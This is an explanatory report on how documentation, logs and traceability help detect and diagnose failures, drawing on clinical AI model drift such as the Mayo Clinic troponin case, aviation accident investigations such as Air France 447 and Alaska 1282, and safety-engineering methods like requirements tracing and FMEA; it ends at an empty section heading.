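# Documentation, traceability and the detection of AI system failures

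## What are documentation and traceability, and where do they act on a failure?

Documentation and traceability are ways of keeping evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that people can later find out what it did and how it came to do it. Documentation is what people write about a system: its purpose, data, tests, limits, changes and known problems. Traceability is the ability to follow links from an outcome back to the inputs, model version, data, requirements and decisions behind it, and from those forward to the outcome. Both practices are older than machine learning. Air accident investigators depend on them when they compare a flight recorder with maintenance records, and programmers do when they trace a crash to a line of code. AI systems add a difficulty because many of them keep producing plausible output after something has gone wrong, so no crash prompts anyone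 to investigate.

### A laboratory code at the Mayo Clinic

In 2018 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, began using Control Tower, a model that estimates which inpatients need palliative care (care that relieves symptoms rather than curing disease). The model takes 126 features (input variables such as vital signs and laboratory results), and hospital software calls it about 80,000 times a day. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that began when clinicians adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage. The new code was not in the training data, and the software did not link it to the troponin feature. Control Tower kept issuing scores, but its input data made it look as if doctors were ordering fewer and fewer troponin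 tests.

The team found out because four of its members took monthly turns checking a monitoring page every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes on a good day. The page compared each feature's recent values with the training data. The team saw the gradual decline in troponin tests, traced it to the code change and added the new codes to the feature. The error log that Faust and colleagues published records the episode in one line, dated July 30, 2021: "Troponin issues fixed causing covariate drift in model scores." (Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs.) It is unclear from that line alone whether the lost tests or the repair caused the drift, but the longer account in the article suggests it was probably the lost tests.

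Changes of this kind can make a model perform much worse. Nestor (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on older patient records and tested them on later years. After a system-wide change in record-keeping in 2008, the AUROC of a model that predicted deaths fell by 0.29. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Grouping the raw entries into expert-defined clinical concepts, which is roughly the Mayo repair done in advance, reduced the drop to 0.06.

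*AI Gone Astray* (2022) examines the 2015 switch from the international diagnosis codes ICD-9 to their successor, ICD-10. The researchers rebuilt two commercial models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from their published feature lists. The performance scores of the models that used the software company Epic's features fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over time, and the researchers named the code switch as a major cause. These models were replicas, though, and a hospital that retrained its own model during that time might have seen a smaller drop.

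### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study the dependability of computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Many faults never produce a failure, because a fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and an error can disappear before it reaches the output.

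At the Mayo Clinic, the fault was that the mapping from laboratory codes to the troponin feature did not include the new code. It stayed dormant until clinicians began to use that code. The error was that the patient's data in the software then showed no troponin test, although one had been done. This error led to a failure only if the missing test changed the score shown to the palliative care staff, which it did not do for patients whose scores hardly depended on troponin.

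The words "adjudged or hypothesized" imply that somebody has to decide where the search for a cause stops. The fault could just as well be that nobody told the model's maintainers about the new code, or that the software accepted unknown codes without a warning. The choice matters because people correct the fault they have named. Adding the new codes fixed the troponin problem but left Control Tower exposed to the next upstream change, and in November 2022 a restructured store of diagnosis codes broke one of its queries.

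Avizienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This broader definition is useful for learned models, whose developers seldom write down the intended behaviour in full. A failure, then, is an event in which a system does not behave as it was supposed to, and a fault is an underlying defect that can cause a failure, such as a bug, bad training data or a wrong setting. An incident is a failure that caused harm or could have, and a near miss is an incident that caused none.

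### Documents, logs and links

Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of work for a US commission on AI and national security, treat documentation and infrastructure for traceability as separate tasks. Their list of what to document includes the origin and intended uses of the data, the algorithms, the test methods and results, the maintenance the system will need, and the connections and dependencies between systems. A record of these dependencies might have helped at the Mayo Clinic, because laboratory staff who know that a model reads their codes also know whom to warn. The infrastructure consists of tools for measurement, logging and monitoring. Horvitz and colleagues note that logs of a system's operation can support the analysis of an accident afterwards.

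Strictly speaking, a log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. The Mayo "error log" is documentation, because the team compiled it later from emails between IT staff and data scientists. It can contain only what somebody noticed and wrote about. Thirteen of its fourteen entries concern technical trouble such as timeouts, delays, reboots and broken queries. In the remaining entry, on troponin, the software ran normally but the data had changed. The entries are a convenience sample, so they don't measure how common such cases are. The imbalance is still to be expected, because people are more likely to email about a crashed server than about input data that gradually becomes sparser.

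Log entries are of limited use until they are linked. A trace links them through shared identifiers, so that an investigator can follow one request through every component it touched. For an AI agent (a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a command line), the equivalent is the transcript, which stores the instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results from one run. Lineage is the part of traceability that records which data, code and settings produced a given model. In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) argue that every clinical release should have a locked model version and a record of the data snapshot and software dependencies behind it. They also argue that the performance claim should be reassessed whenever someone modifies an input mapping, as happened in the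 troponin repair.

Much of AI developers' documentation follows a few standard forms. A model card is a short record of what a model is for, how it performs, and how that performance varies between groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), partly to let potential users compare models before choosing one. They intended a card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposal, including the model's version, its training data and a contact for the people responsible. A datasheet records why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains and which uses suit it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) asks for a similar document, the data card. A system card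 covers a whole product, meaning one or more models with their safeguards and test results, and developers of large language models often publish one at release.

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* that model cards and data cards are limited because they mainly describe how a system is configured, not the operational history of individual pieces of data. A model card for Control Tower could have listed troponin among the inputs, but a card written at launch could not have included a code the clinic adopted later.

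### Traceability and explainability

Traceability concerns what happened, and with which inputs, model and data, while explainability concerns why the model computed what it did from those inputs. People often confuse the two. Li and Plebani define algorithmic traceability as the capacity to reconstruct, audit and reproduce the computational path to an output. This requires records from every stage, but no insight into the model's inner workings.

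The troponin case shows the difference between explaining a prediction and tracing its data. If an analyst had applied SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a single prediction, it might have correctly indicated that the missing troponin result lowered the patient's score. It could not have revealed that the laboratory had run the test. To discover that, the analyst would have needed to follow the result from the laboratory system to the point where the software dropped it. Even a complete trace, however, would not explain why the model gives troponin the weight it does. Li and Plebani treat explanations as one part of a wider body of evidence, because explaining a single prediction does not show how the model behaves in general.

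Chen and colleagues make the same distinction within the training process. Researchers can estimate how strongly each training example influenced a prediction, but they usually do this afterwards, without linking the estimates to a record of when training used the example or what state the model was in. Chen and colleagues' system logs each example's role and the training events around it, and attaches the influence scores to saved versions of the model. A patient could then find out whether a hospital had used her data for training or only for testing, which an influence score alone cannot prove.

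### Recorded, noticed, diagnosed, corrected

A record leads to a repair only if four things happen. The system or its users must record evidence of the failure, someone must notice the failure (detection), someone must establish why it occurred (diagnosis), and someone must change something so that it does not recur (correction).

Suppose that records capture 90 percent of a system's failures, that people notice 30 percent of those, find the cause of 70 percent of the ones they notice, and correct 80 percent of the ones they diagnose. The share of failures that end in a correction is then

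0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15.

These numbers are invented and only illustrate the structure. Improving a step that succeeds with probability *p* can raise the overall probability by a factor of at most 1/*p*, so the weakest step has the most room for improvement.

| Step | Assumed chance | Share corrected if this step alone became perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Noticed | 0.3 | 0.50 |
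| Diagnosed | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Corrected | 0.8 | 0.19 |

Perfect recording raises the result only from 0.15 to 0.17, while doubling the chance that a failure is noticed, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises it to 0.30. Noticing looks like a weak step in at least one field, healthcare. In the interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions or research groups monitored their deployed models by ad hoc methods, and an informatics chief at a large medical centre recalled that their institution had monitored nothing about five years earlier.

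This calculation is too simple in at least two ways. First, it treats recording as a yes-or-no matter, but what a record contains affects every later step. The Mayo team stored the daily distribution of each feature, so a fall in troponin tests was visible. A log of only the final scores would have made the problem harder to notice and diagnose. Better records can therefore help more than the step from 0.15 to 0.17 suggests, if someone looks at them. Second, documentation also helps with noticing, because people need some description of normal behaviour to recognise anything odd. Even with that description, they may disagree about what needs action. Faust and colleagues remark that one analyst may dismiss a 5 percent shift in a feature while another wants to act at once, and their team settled such disagreements by email.

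The sum also leaves out failures that people discover through harm or complaints, without any record. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, after nurses reported that it was alerting too often. In a case like this, records start to matter at diagnosis, when someone has to work out why the alerts increased.

### Silent and distributed failures

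In this report, as in most writing about AI, a silent failure is one in which the system returns a normal-looking but wrong result and raises no error. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure without a warning "unsignaled" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the example of a large healthcare organisation in which four AI systems stayed the same while the hospital around them changed. One system estimated the risk that an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours. In the first six months after deployment, its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. A slope of 1 means that the estimated risks are spread about as widely as the real ones; at 0.71 the system was exaggerating the differences between patients. Anyone watching only the AUROC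 would have noticed little wrong, because the system still ranked patients reasonably well. But staff were using a list based on a fixed risk threshold, so the accuracy of the risk estimates mattered as well as the ranking.

Checking the estimates means waiting for patients' outcomes, which took one to three days to arrive for that system and two to eight weeks for another of the four. Missing inputs were visible at the time of prediction, and in the intensive-care system they were much more strongly associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patient demographics were (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.05). This is a single-author study of one organisation, and the associations do not establish causes, but it suggests that logging inputs can provide a warning before the outcomes are known.

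A distributed failure has causes or effects in several components, agents or organisations, and cannot be fully observed from any one of them. The Mayo case was a small example. The laboratory's new code worked for the laboratory, and the model's software did what its developers had written. Avizienis and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a failure of one component reaches the next as a fault, so whoever notices the symptom may be several steps away from its origin.

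The effects of a failure can also be scattered across hospitals. The over-alerting that bothered nurses in Michigan also occurred elsewhere. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a comparison of sepsis alerts before and after the start of the pandemic at hospitals in four health systems, all using the same vendor's model. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent between the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence. Total alerts per day rose by 43 percent while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35 percent. A single hospital could not tell from its own alerts whether the problem was local. The researchers suggested that the pandemic had degraded the model by changing the mix of patients,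 although some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients may well have been sicker.

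## How do aviation investigators use records to find and fix causes?

When an airliner crashes, the evidence about the cause is usually spread across several organisations, such as the airline, the manufacturer, its suppliers and air traffic control, often in different countries. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out how governments should bring that evidence together. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, published the current edition of the annex in July 2024.

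### From notification to final report

The country where an accident happens normally investigates it. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airline trade association IATA, that country must promptly notify the countries of registry, design, manufacture and operator. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. The notified countries send back what they know about the aircraft and its crew, and each may appoint a representative, with advisers, to take part in the investigation.

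The investigating country must protect the evidence and keep the wreckage in safe custody for as long as the investigation requires. Its investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator and anyone else who could interfere, because the regulator's oversight may be part of the cause. Proposals for an AI accident investigator borrow this arrangement.

In a large investigation, specialised groups collect facts on matters such as flight operations or witnesses. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) tells each group to include all the relevant facts, even those it does not consider significant to its findings, and says the final report should include conflicting evidence. The report presents the facts first, then the analysis, the findings and causes, and finally the safety recommendations. Because the facts are separate from the analysis, a reader who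 rejects the analysis can still use them.

The other countries get 30 days to comment on a draft, or up to 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating country must either work their comments into the report or, if the commenting countries prefer, append the technical points on which they could not agree. It then publishes the final report, within twelve months of the accident if possible. If the report takes longer, the investigating country issues a progress statement on each anniversary.

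Investigators often miss the twelve-month target. ICAO's manual cites a review of 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016. Of the final reports that were made public, 25 percent came out within one year, 65 percent within two and 94 percent within four. These percentages would be lower if they included accidents whose reports never became public. For accidents that attract wide public attention, a preliminary report should appear within 30 days, which lets other operators learn the basic facts long before investigators have determined the causes.

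Investigators generally cannot force anyone to act on a recommendation, but they can keep a public record of the replies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) classifies each reply to its recommendations as acceptable or unacceptable. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the NTSB's report on a panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, includes the histories of several recommendations. In 2011 the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to require pilots to practise communicating in oxygen masks. The FAA planned a notice to its inspectors, but dropped the plan in 2013 and issued guidance instead. The board closed the recommendation in 2018 as "Unacceptable Action". On flight 1282 the pilots took off their masks to hear each other better, but heard only a loud noise in their headsets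 because the mask microphones were still on.

### Prevention and blame

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. The usual argument for this rule is that investigators depend on pilots, mechanics and managers to tell them what happened, and people say less when their words could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

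Under the rule, people can still face court proceedings, and investigators can still report their mistakes. The French investigation authority, the BEA, states in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that its work is separate from any judicial proceedings about blame. Its list of causes for that accident, the loss of Air France flight 447, includes "inappropriate control inputs" by the pilots. A court would ask whether the pilots were at fault, while the BEA asked why trained pilots had made those inputs, and addressed recommendations to those responsible for training, simulators and cockpit design.

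### What the recorders keep

Most of the automatic evidence comes from three devices. Flight 1282 carried all of them, and they came through the accident very differently.

| Device | What it keeps | Minimum length on that aircraft | What investigators recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Measurements such as altitude and cabin pressure warnings | 25 hours | About 68 hours, including the accident flight |
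| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls and other cockpit sounds | 2 hours | No sound from the accident flight |
| Quick access recorder | Flight data for the airline's own use | None in law | About 32 hours: the accident flight and the eight before it |

The cockpit voice recorder picks up engine noise, warnings and clicks as well as conversation. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events. They can also judge how busy or tired the crew was and what the pilots believed was happening. The data recorder may show that a pilot pulled back on the controls, but the voice recording is more likely to show why.

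Airlines mainly use the quick access recorder to study flights where nothing goes wrong, so it has no crash protection. They copy its data after ordinary flights and run software that checks each flight against set limits, such as limits on speed or rate of descent close to the ground. Analysts review the flights that exceeded a limit and check whether such flights are becoming more common at a particular airport or with a particular type of aircraft. If crews often approach one runway too fast, the airline can discover this and change the procedure before there is an accident.

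This monitoring can find only problems that affect something the aircraft measures. The panel that blew out of flight 1282 had been gradually moving upwards, by fractions of an inch, during earlier flights. No sensor measured its position, and cabin pressure on the accident flight was normal until the panel blew out, so routine monitoring would almost certainly have missed the movement. After the accident, Boeing engineers used 106,008 load values from the same data, covering nine flights, to estimate how much bumps and descents had reduced the panel's effective weight. They found that at one moment it had fallen from 63 pounds to about 25.

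### Air France 447: two years without the recorders

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Searchers found the first floating debris five days later (*AF447 Underwater Search and Recovery Operations*, 2011). They searched unsuccessfully for signals from the recorders' underwater beacons from 10 June to 10 July 2009, the dates given in BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France*. Searchers located the wreckage only on 2 April 2011, during the fourth undersea campaign, and recovered the two recorders on 1 and 2 May (*BEA Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009*, 2012).

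Until then the BEA had the debris and maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically. These gave it some idea of what had happened, including trouble with the airspeed readings. But the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said at a 2012 conference that without the recorders "the investigation could not be conclusive", according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Investigators reconstructed the last four minutes from the recorders. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots did not connect the faulty readings with the procedure for them, and their inputs destabilised the flight path. When the captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had already stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

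The BEA's recommendations changed once it had this evidence. Those in its second interim report, issued before the recovery, concerned flight recorders and aircraft certification. The third interim report, issued after the recovery, was the first to make recommendations on flight operations, and the final report added others on pilot training, simulators and cockpit ergonomics. Investigators could not have justified these later recommendations from floating debris, because it could not show that a serviceable aircraft had stayed in a stall until impact while its crew failed to recognise the stall.

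Even with a full readout of the recorders, the BEA says only that ice crystals "likely" blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The recorders stored the wrong airspeed readings, but no sensor recorded ice, and any ice was gone by the time of the investigation.

### Lion Air 610: what the previous crew left out

Investigators use flight recorders after an accident, but between flights mechanics rely largely on what the last crew wrote in the aircraft's log. The loss of Lion Air flight 610 shows how important even a short log entry can be.

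On 28 October 2018 a crew flew a Boeing 737 MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The sensor's false readings set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and caused software to keep pushing the nose down until the crew cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail. The captain logged disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but left out the stick shaker and the nose-down movements. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the logged symptoms and released the aircraft. It crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

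Indonesia's accident investigators listed the incomplete entry among the contributing factors because it left the mechanics and the next crew without information. Nobody can know whether a fuller entry would have led the mechanics to the sensor, but it would at least have told them that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down. The flight data recorder held the missing symptoms, but nobody had a reason to read it overnight.

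### Alaska 1282: a form that nobody filled in

Investigators of the Alaska Airlines flight 1282 accident were missing a form from the factory. On 5 January 2024, as the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, separated from the fuselage at about 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft had made only 154 flights. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from moving upwards, but the NTSB found that they had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

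Boeing workers had removed the bolts and opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five badly fitted rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps for restoring the part and the inspections that must follow, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without its bolts, and no inspector checked the closure because the system had no record that anyone had opened it. The next day, an inspector signed off the area after confirming that the rivet work had its signatures, without looking at the aircraft.

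The form therefore mattered for noticing a problem as well as for investigating it later, because creating the form would have called for an inspection. Its absence was hard to notice, and nobody noticed it was missing until the NTSB looked for it after the accident.

The NTSB pieced together a timeline from sources that Boeing had never meant as production records, including text messages, emails, timecards, badge logs for entry to the fuselage and entries in a tool for tracking overdue work. One entry in that tool, from the evening before the plug was opened, was a reminder to staff to write a removal record first. A photograph that workers had exchanged while discussing the cabin interior showed that at about 18:39 on 19 September the plug was closed, with no bolts in the three visible places. Security video might have shown who closed it, but Boeing kept its recordings for only 30 days.

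The NTSB took written statements from dozens of people and interviewed 17 members of Boeing's production line, but none of them said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. The no-blame rule evidently doesn't guarantee candour, although it's possible that none of them knew. Without a name, the board could not find out whether the worker had misunderstood the rules or ignored them. It could still explain why such an omission was likely. The instruction for removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Only one member of the 24-person door team had real experience with plugs, and he was on leave both days.

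A record can also be wrong. Earlier that month, a contract mechanic had stamped the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff found that somebody had only painted over them. The mechanic later said he had confused the aircraft with another one. Boeing caught the mistake because an entry existed and somebody compared it with the rivets.

Missing entries are harder to count. In January 2024 a search of Boeing's production system found 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed a plug, all with removal records. The search could find only documented openings, so it could not show how often workers had opened a plug without recording it. It would have missed the opening on the accident aircraft.

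Some of the corrections relied more on paperwork than others. Boeing had already revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023 without reducing the problems. In June 2024 it revised the instruction again, added training and let only workers who had completed it start a removal record. That restriction helps only if untrained workers then leave the part alone. Boeing and its supplier also designed extra retaining devices for the plug. Workers could not install the cabin wall until they had engaged the devices, and lanyards would leave any removed bolts hanging in view. The design was still going through certification in May 2025. Once fitted, it should make an incomplete closure visible even if nobody has filled in a form.

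### Two hours of sound

The voice recorder on flight 1282 kept running after the landing. The crew were supposed to pull its circuit breaker, if possible, once the aircraft was secure, but did not, and by the time maintenance staff arrived the recorder had recorded over the whole flight. The recovered sound began about 80 minutes after the plug separated. The NTSB still traced the cause to the factory, but it could not explain why the captain and a flight attendant had failed to reach each other over the interphone, so it could not determine whether equipment, procedures or training needed to change.

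A two-hour cockpit voice recorder is more likely to preserve evidence of a crash than of a near miss. A crash cuts the power, so the last two hours of sound are kept. After a near miss, the recorder keeps running and records over the evidence. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that lost useful recordings in this way. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be.

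A near miss in July 2017 led directly to the campaign for longer recordings. An Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recording was gone by the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require 25-hour recorders on new aircraft. ICAO had already adopted that standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built after January 2021, and European rules matched it.

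The FAA published its final rule in February 2026, more than seven years after the request. Cost hardly explains the delay, since the agency estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one and that the total cost will be $69.7 million over 20 years. According to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of 10 August 2026, the requirement already covers airliners built since 16 May 2025. It will extend to smaller categories of new aircraft in 2027 and 2029. A law that Congress passed in 2024 gives existing airliners until 16 May 2030 to comply, and some will presumably keep losing recordings until then.

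The alternative, getting people to save the recording in time, has worked poorly. In 2002 the NTSB asked for procedures to switch off the recorder after an incident, and in 2003 the FAA advised operators to adopt them, but crews were still forgetting two decades later. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible as well as pilots, which gives a busy crew some backup.

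### Learning from near misses

Longer recordings help only if an investigator hears about the near miss. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 struck a mountain ridge in Virginia on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

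The FAA set up a shared reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes are not covered.

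Confidentiality makes people more willing to report, but it also makes the reports harder to check, because investigators cannot call a pilot back once the identifying details have been removed. The reports are much better at revealing that a hazard exists than at measuring it, since nobody can calculate from them how often a problem occurs. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that its pilots have started to report. Crews also cannot report errors they never noticed, so the total number of near misses is unknown.

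### Hindsight, and accidents that announce themselves

Investigators also know the outcome, which the people they study did not know at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events. People he told of a particular outcome judged it more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

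Detailed records helped the investigators of flight 1282 avoid a plausible but false explanation, that someone had missed a warning of the sudden loss of cabin pressure. A warning light for the cabin pressure system had come on during four earlier flights, including one on each of the two days before the accident. The pressure controllers' memory showed the same fault each time, which their manufacturer traced to a microchip that failed intermittently. On the two most recent of these flights, the backup controller had taken over and the pressure had stayed normal. The NTSB found no evidence that the fault was connected to the plug's movement.

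In other cases records can encourage hindsight. The NTSB calls earlier breaches of Boeing's removal instruction precursors to the accident, and points to 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. These look alarming to anyone who knows about the missing bolts, but at the time they were among many other problems. FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged breaches at the factory in the year before October 2023, and none of those entries mentioned the instruction. It is fairer to judge people by what they wrote before they knew the outcome. By that test, Boeing was aware of the problem but failed to act on it. It opened a risk assessment of removals in June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, and had not finished it by the time of the accident. The BEA took a similar precaution with Air France 447 when it reconstructed the information available to the crew, so that readers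 could judge the pilots' decisions by what their displays had shown.

All of these investigations began with an obvious failure. Air France's operations centre alerted the BEA within hours of losing contact with flight 447, and the hole at row 26 of flight 1282 was impossible to miss. The missing bolts had produced no such obvious sign on previous flights, and neither did the Mayo Clinic's model when it stopped receiving troponin results. If a failure goes unnoticed, there may be no investigation even when the records are good.

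## How does safety engineering trace a fault, and what changes when a component is learned?

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure. Safety engineers try to find faults earlier, during development, by recording which part of a system is meant to satisfy which requirement. These records can expose a fault before it causes a failure, so they are especially useful for systems that would fail silently.

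### From requirement to code and back

Developers who follow DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, write requirements at several levels. System requirements state what the equipment must do, and high-level software requirements state what the software must contribute. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them alone. Developers must also maintain links in both directions between the requirements at every level, the source code and the test data (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*).

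Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical traceability link as a comment above a function, giving the number of the requirement that the function fulfils. Engineers generally write these comments by hand. A comment doesn't prove that the code is right, but writing one forces the engineer to think about why the code is there.

Suppose a company is developing a unit that warns pilots when cabin pressure falls. Pilots know this pressure as cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would be equally thin. Part of the company's traceability table might look like this:

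| System requirement | Software requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the crew of low cabin pressure | Switch on the warning when cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet | `check_altitude` | T1, passed |
| Warn the crew of low cabin pressure | Use the backup sensor if the main sensor's reading freezes | `choose_sensor` | None |
| Let the crew silence the horn | Stop the horn when a pilot presses the button | `silence_horn` | T3, passed |
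| Keep evidence for mechanics | Store the time of every warning | `store_warning` | T4, passed |

The second row has no test, so nobody has checked what happens when the main sensor freezes. If `choose_sensor` contains a mistake, the unit could pass every existing test and then give no warning in flight, because the frozen sensor would keep reporting normal pressure. An engineer looking for empty cells would have found the gap before the first flight. After an accident, an investigator could trace the missing warning back to the same row.

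*SWE-052*, NASA's traceability rule for its own software, explains that a design element without code suggests a missing function, while code without a design element is extra functionality. The project team then has to decide whether it needs the extra code and, if so, add the missing requirement. When someone changes a requirement, the traceability links also show which code and tests may need to change.

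This method can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. If the engineers had never thought of a frozen sensor, the table would lack its second row but still look complete. To find missing rows, they need to think about what could go wrong.

### Hazard logs

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a crew not knowing that cabin pressure is falling. Engineers usually record identified hazards in a hazard log, along with their causes, the possible accidents, the estimated risk and measures that could reduce it. People write the hazard log, so it is documentation despite its name. An entry for the pressure unit might list a frozen sensor as a cause and the backup sensor as a control, and link to the software requirement in the second row. NASA requires links between software requirements and hazards even for Class D software, for which it does not require links from design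 to code.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe. They suggest using a table that maps requirements to each known hazard as evidence that the requirements are complete. They concede that nobody can be certain of completeness except in trivial cases. British defence guidance therefore has engineers repeat the hazard analysis throughout a system's life.

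Investigators can also use a hazard log after an incident. If the log listed the hazard, they can ask why the controls did not work. If it did not, the original analysis missed the hazard, and analyses of similar systems may have missed it too.

### Scoring failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each component or process step could fail and works out the effects. In the traditional version, the team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 means the most severe, the most frequent or the least detectable (Al dalain, Beithou and colleagues, 2024). The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number.

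Consider a hospital model that stops receiving a test result because the laboratory has changed a code, as happened at the Mayo Clinic. A team might rate the severity at 8, the occurrence at 3 and the detection at 9, since the model would carry on producing scores:

8 × 3 × 9 = 216.

If the team adds a monitor that compares each day's inputs with the training data, it might lower the detection score to 3:

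8 × 3 × 3 = 72.

These ratings are invented. The monitor makes staff more likely to notice the failure, but it doesn't make the failure rarer or less serious.

Many engineers object to multiplying the scores. The scores are only ranks, so a failure with a detection score of 9 is harder to notice than one with a score of 3, but not necessarily three times harder. Wheeler (2011) criticised the method in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, and a later article in Quality Digest explains that multiplication assumes known distances between the scores, which ranks don't have. The fall from 216 to 72 therefore does not mean that the monitor removed two-thirds of the risk. If the monitor raised the chance of noticing the failure from 10 to 90 percent, for example, the share that went unnoticed would fall by a factor of nine.

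Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores can also make very different failures look equally important. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure that scores 10, 8 and 3 with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240. The first failure can kill a customer, although inspectors catch nearly all the defective parts, while the second is a minor annoyance that usually reaches the customer. Traditional practice partly dealt with this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

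The American car industry association AIAG (2008) had already suggested that companies should not use the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings as their main measure of risk. In a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, AIAG (2019) replaced the product with an action priority. A team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority. Severity influences the result most, followed by occurrence and then detection. This avoids the faulty arithmetic, but whoever designs the table still has to judge which combinations of ratings deserve action.

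Giving detection the least weight makes sense in a factory, where a harmless defect stays harmless even if every inspector misses it. This weighting may suit silent failures less well, because a slightly wrong medical score can affect many more patients if nobody notices it for months. The 2019 handbook also has a separate chapter on monitoring and system response, which probably fits a deployed AI system better.

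### CAST: why each level of control failed

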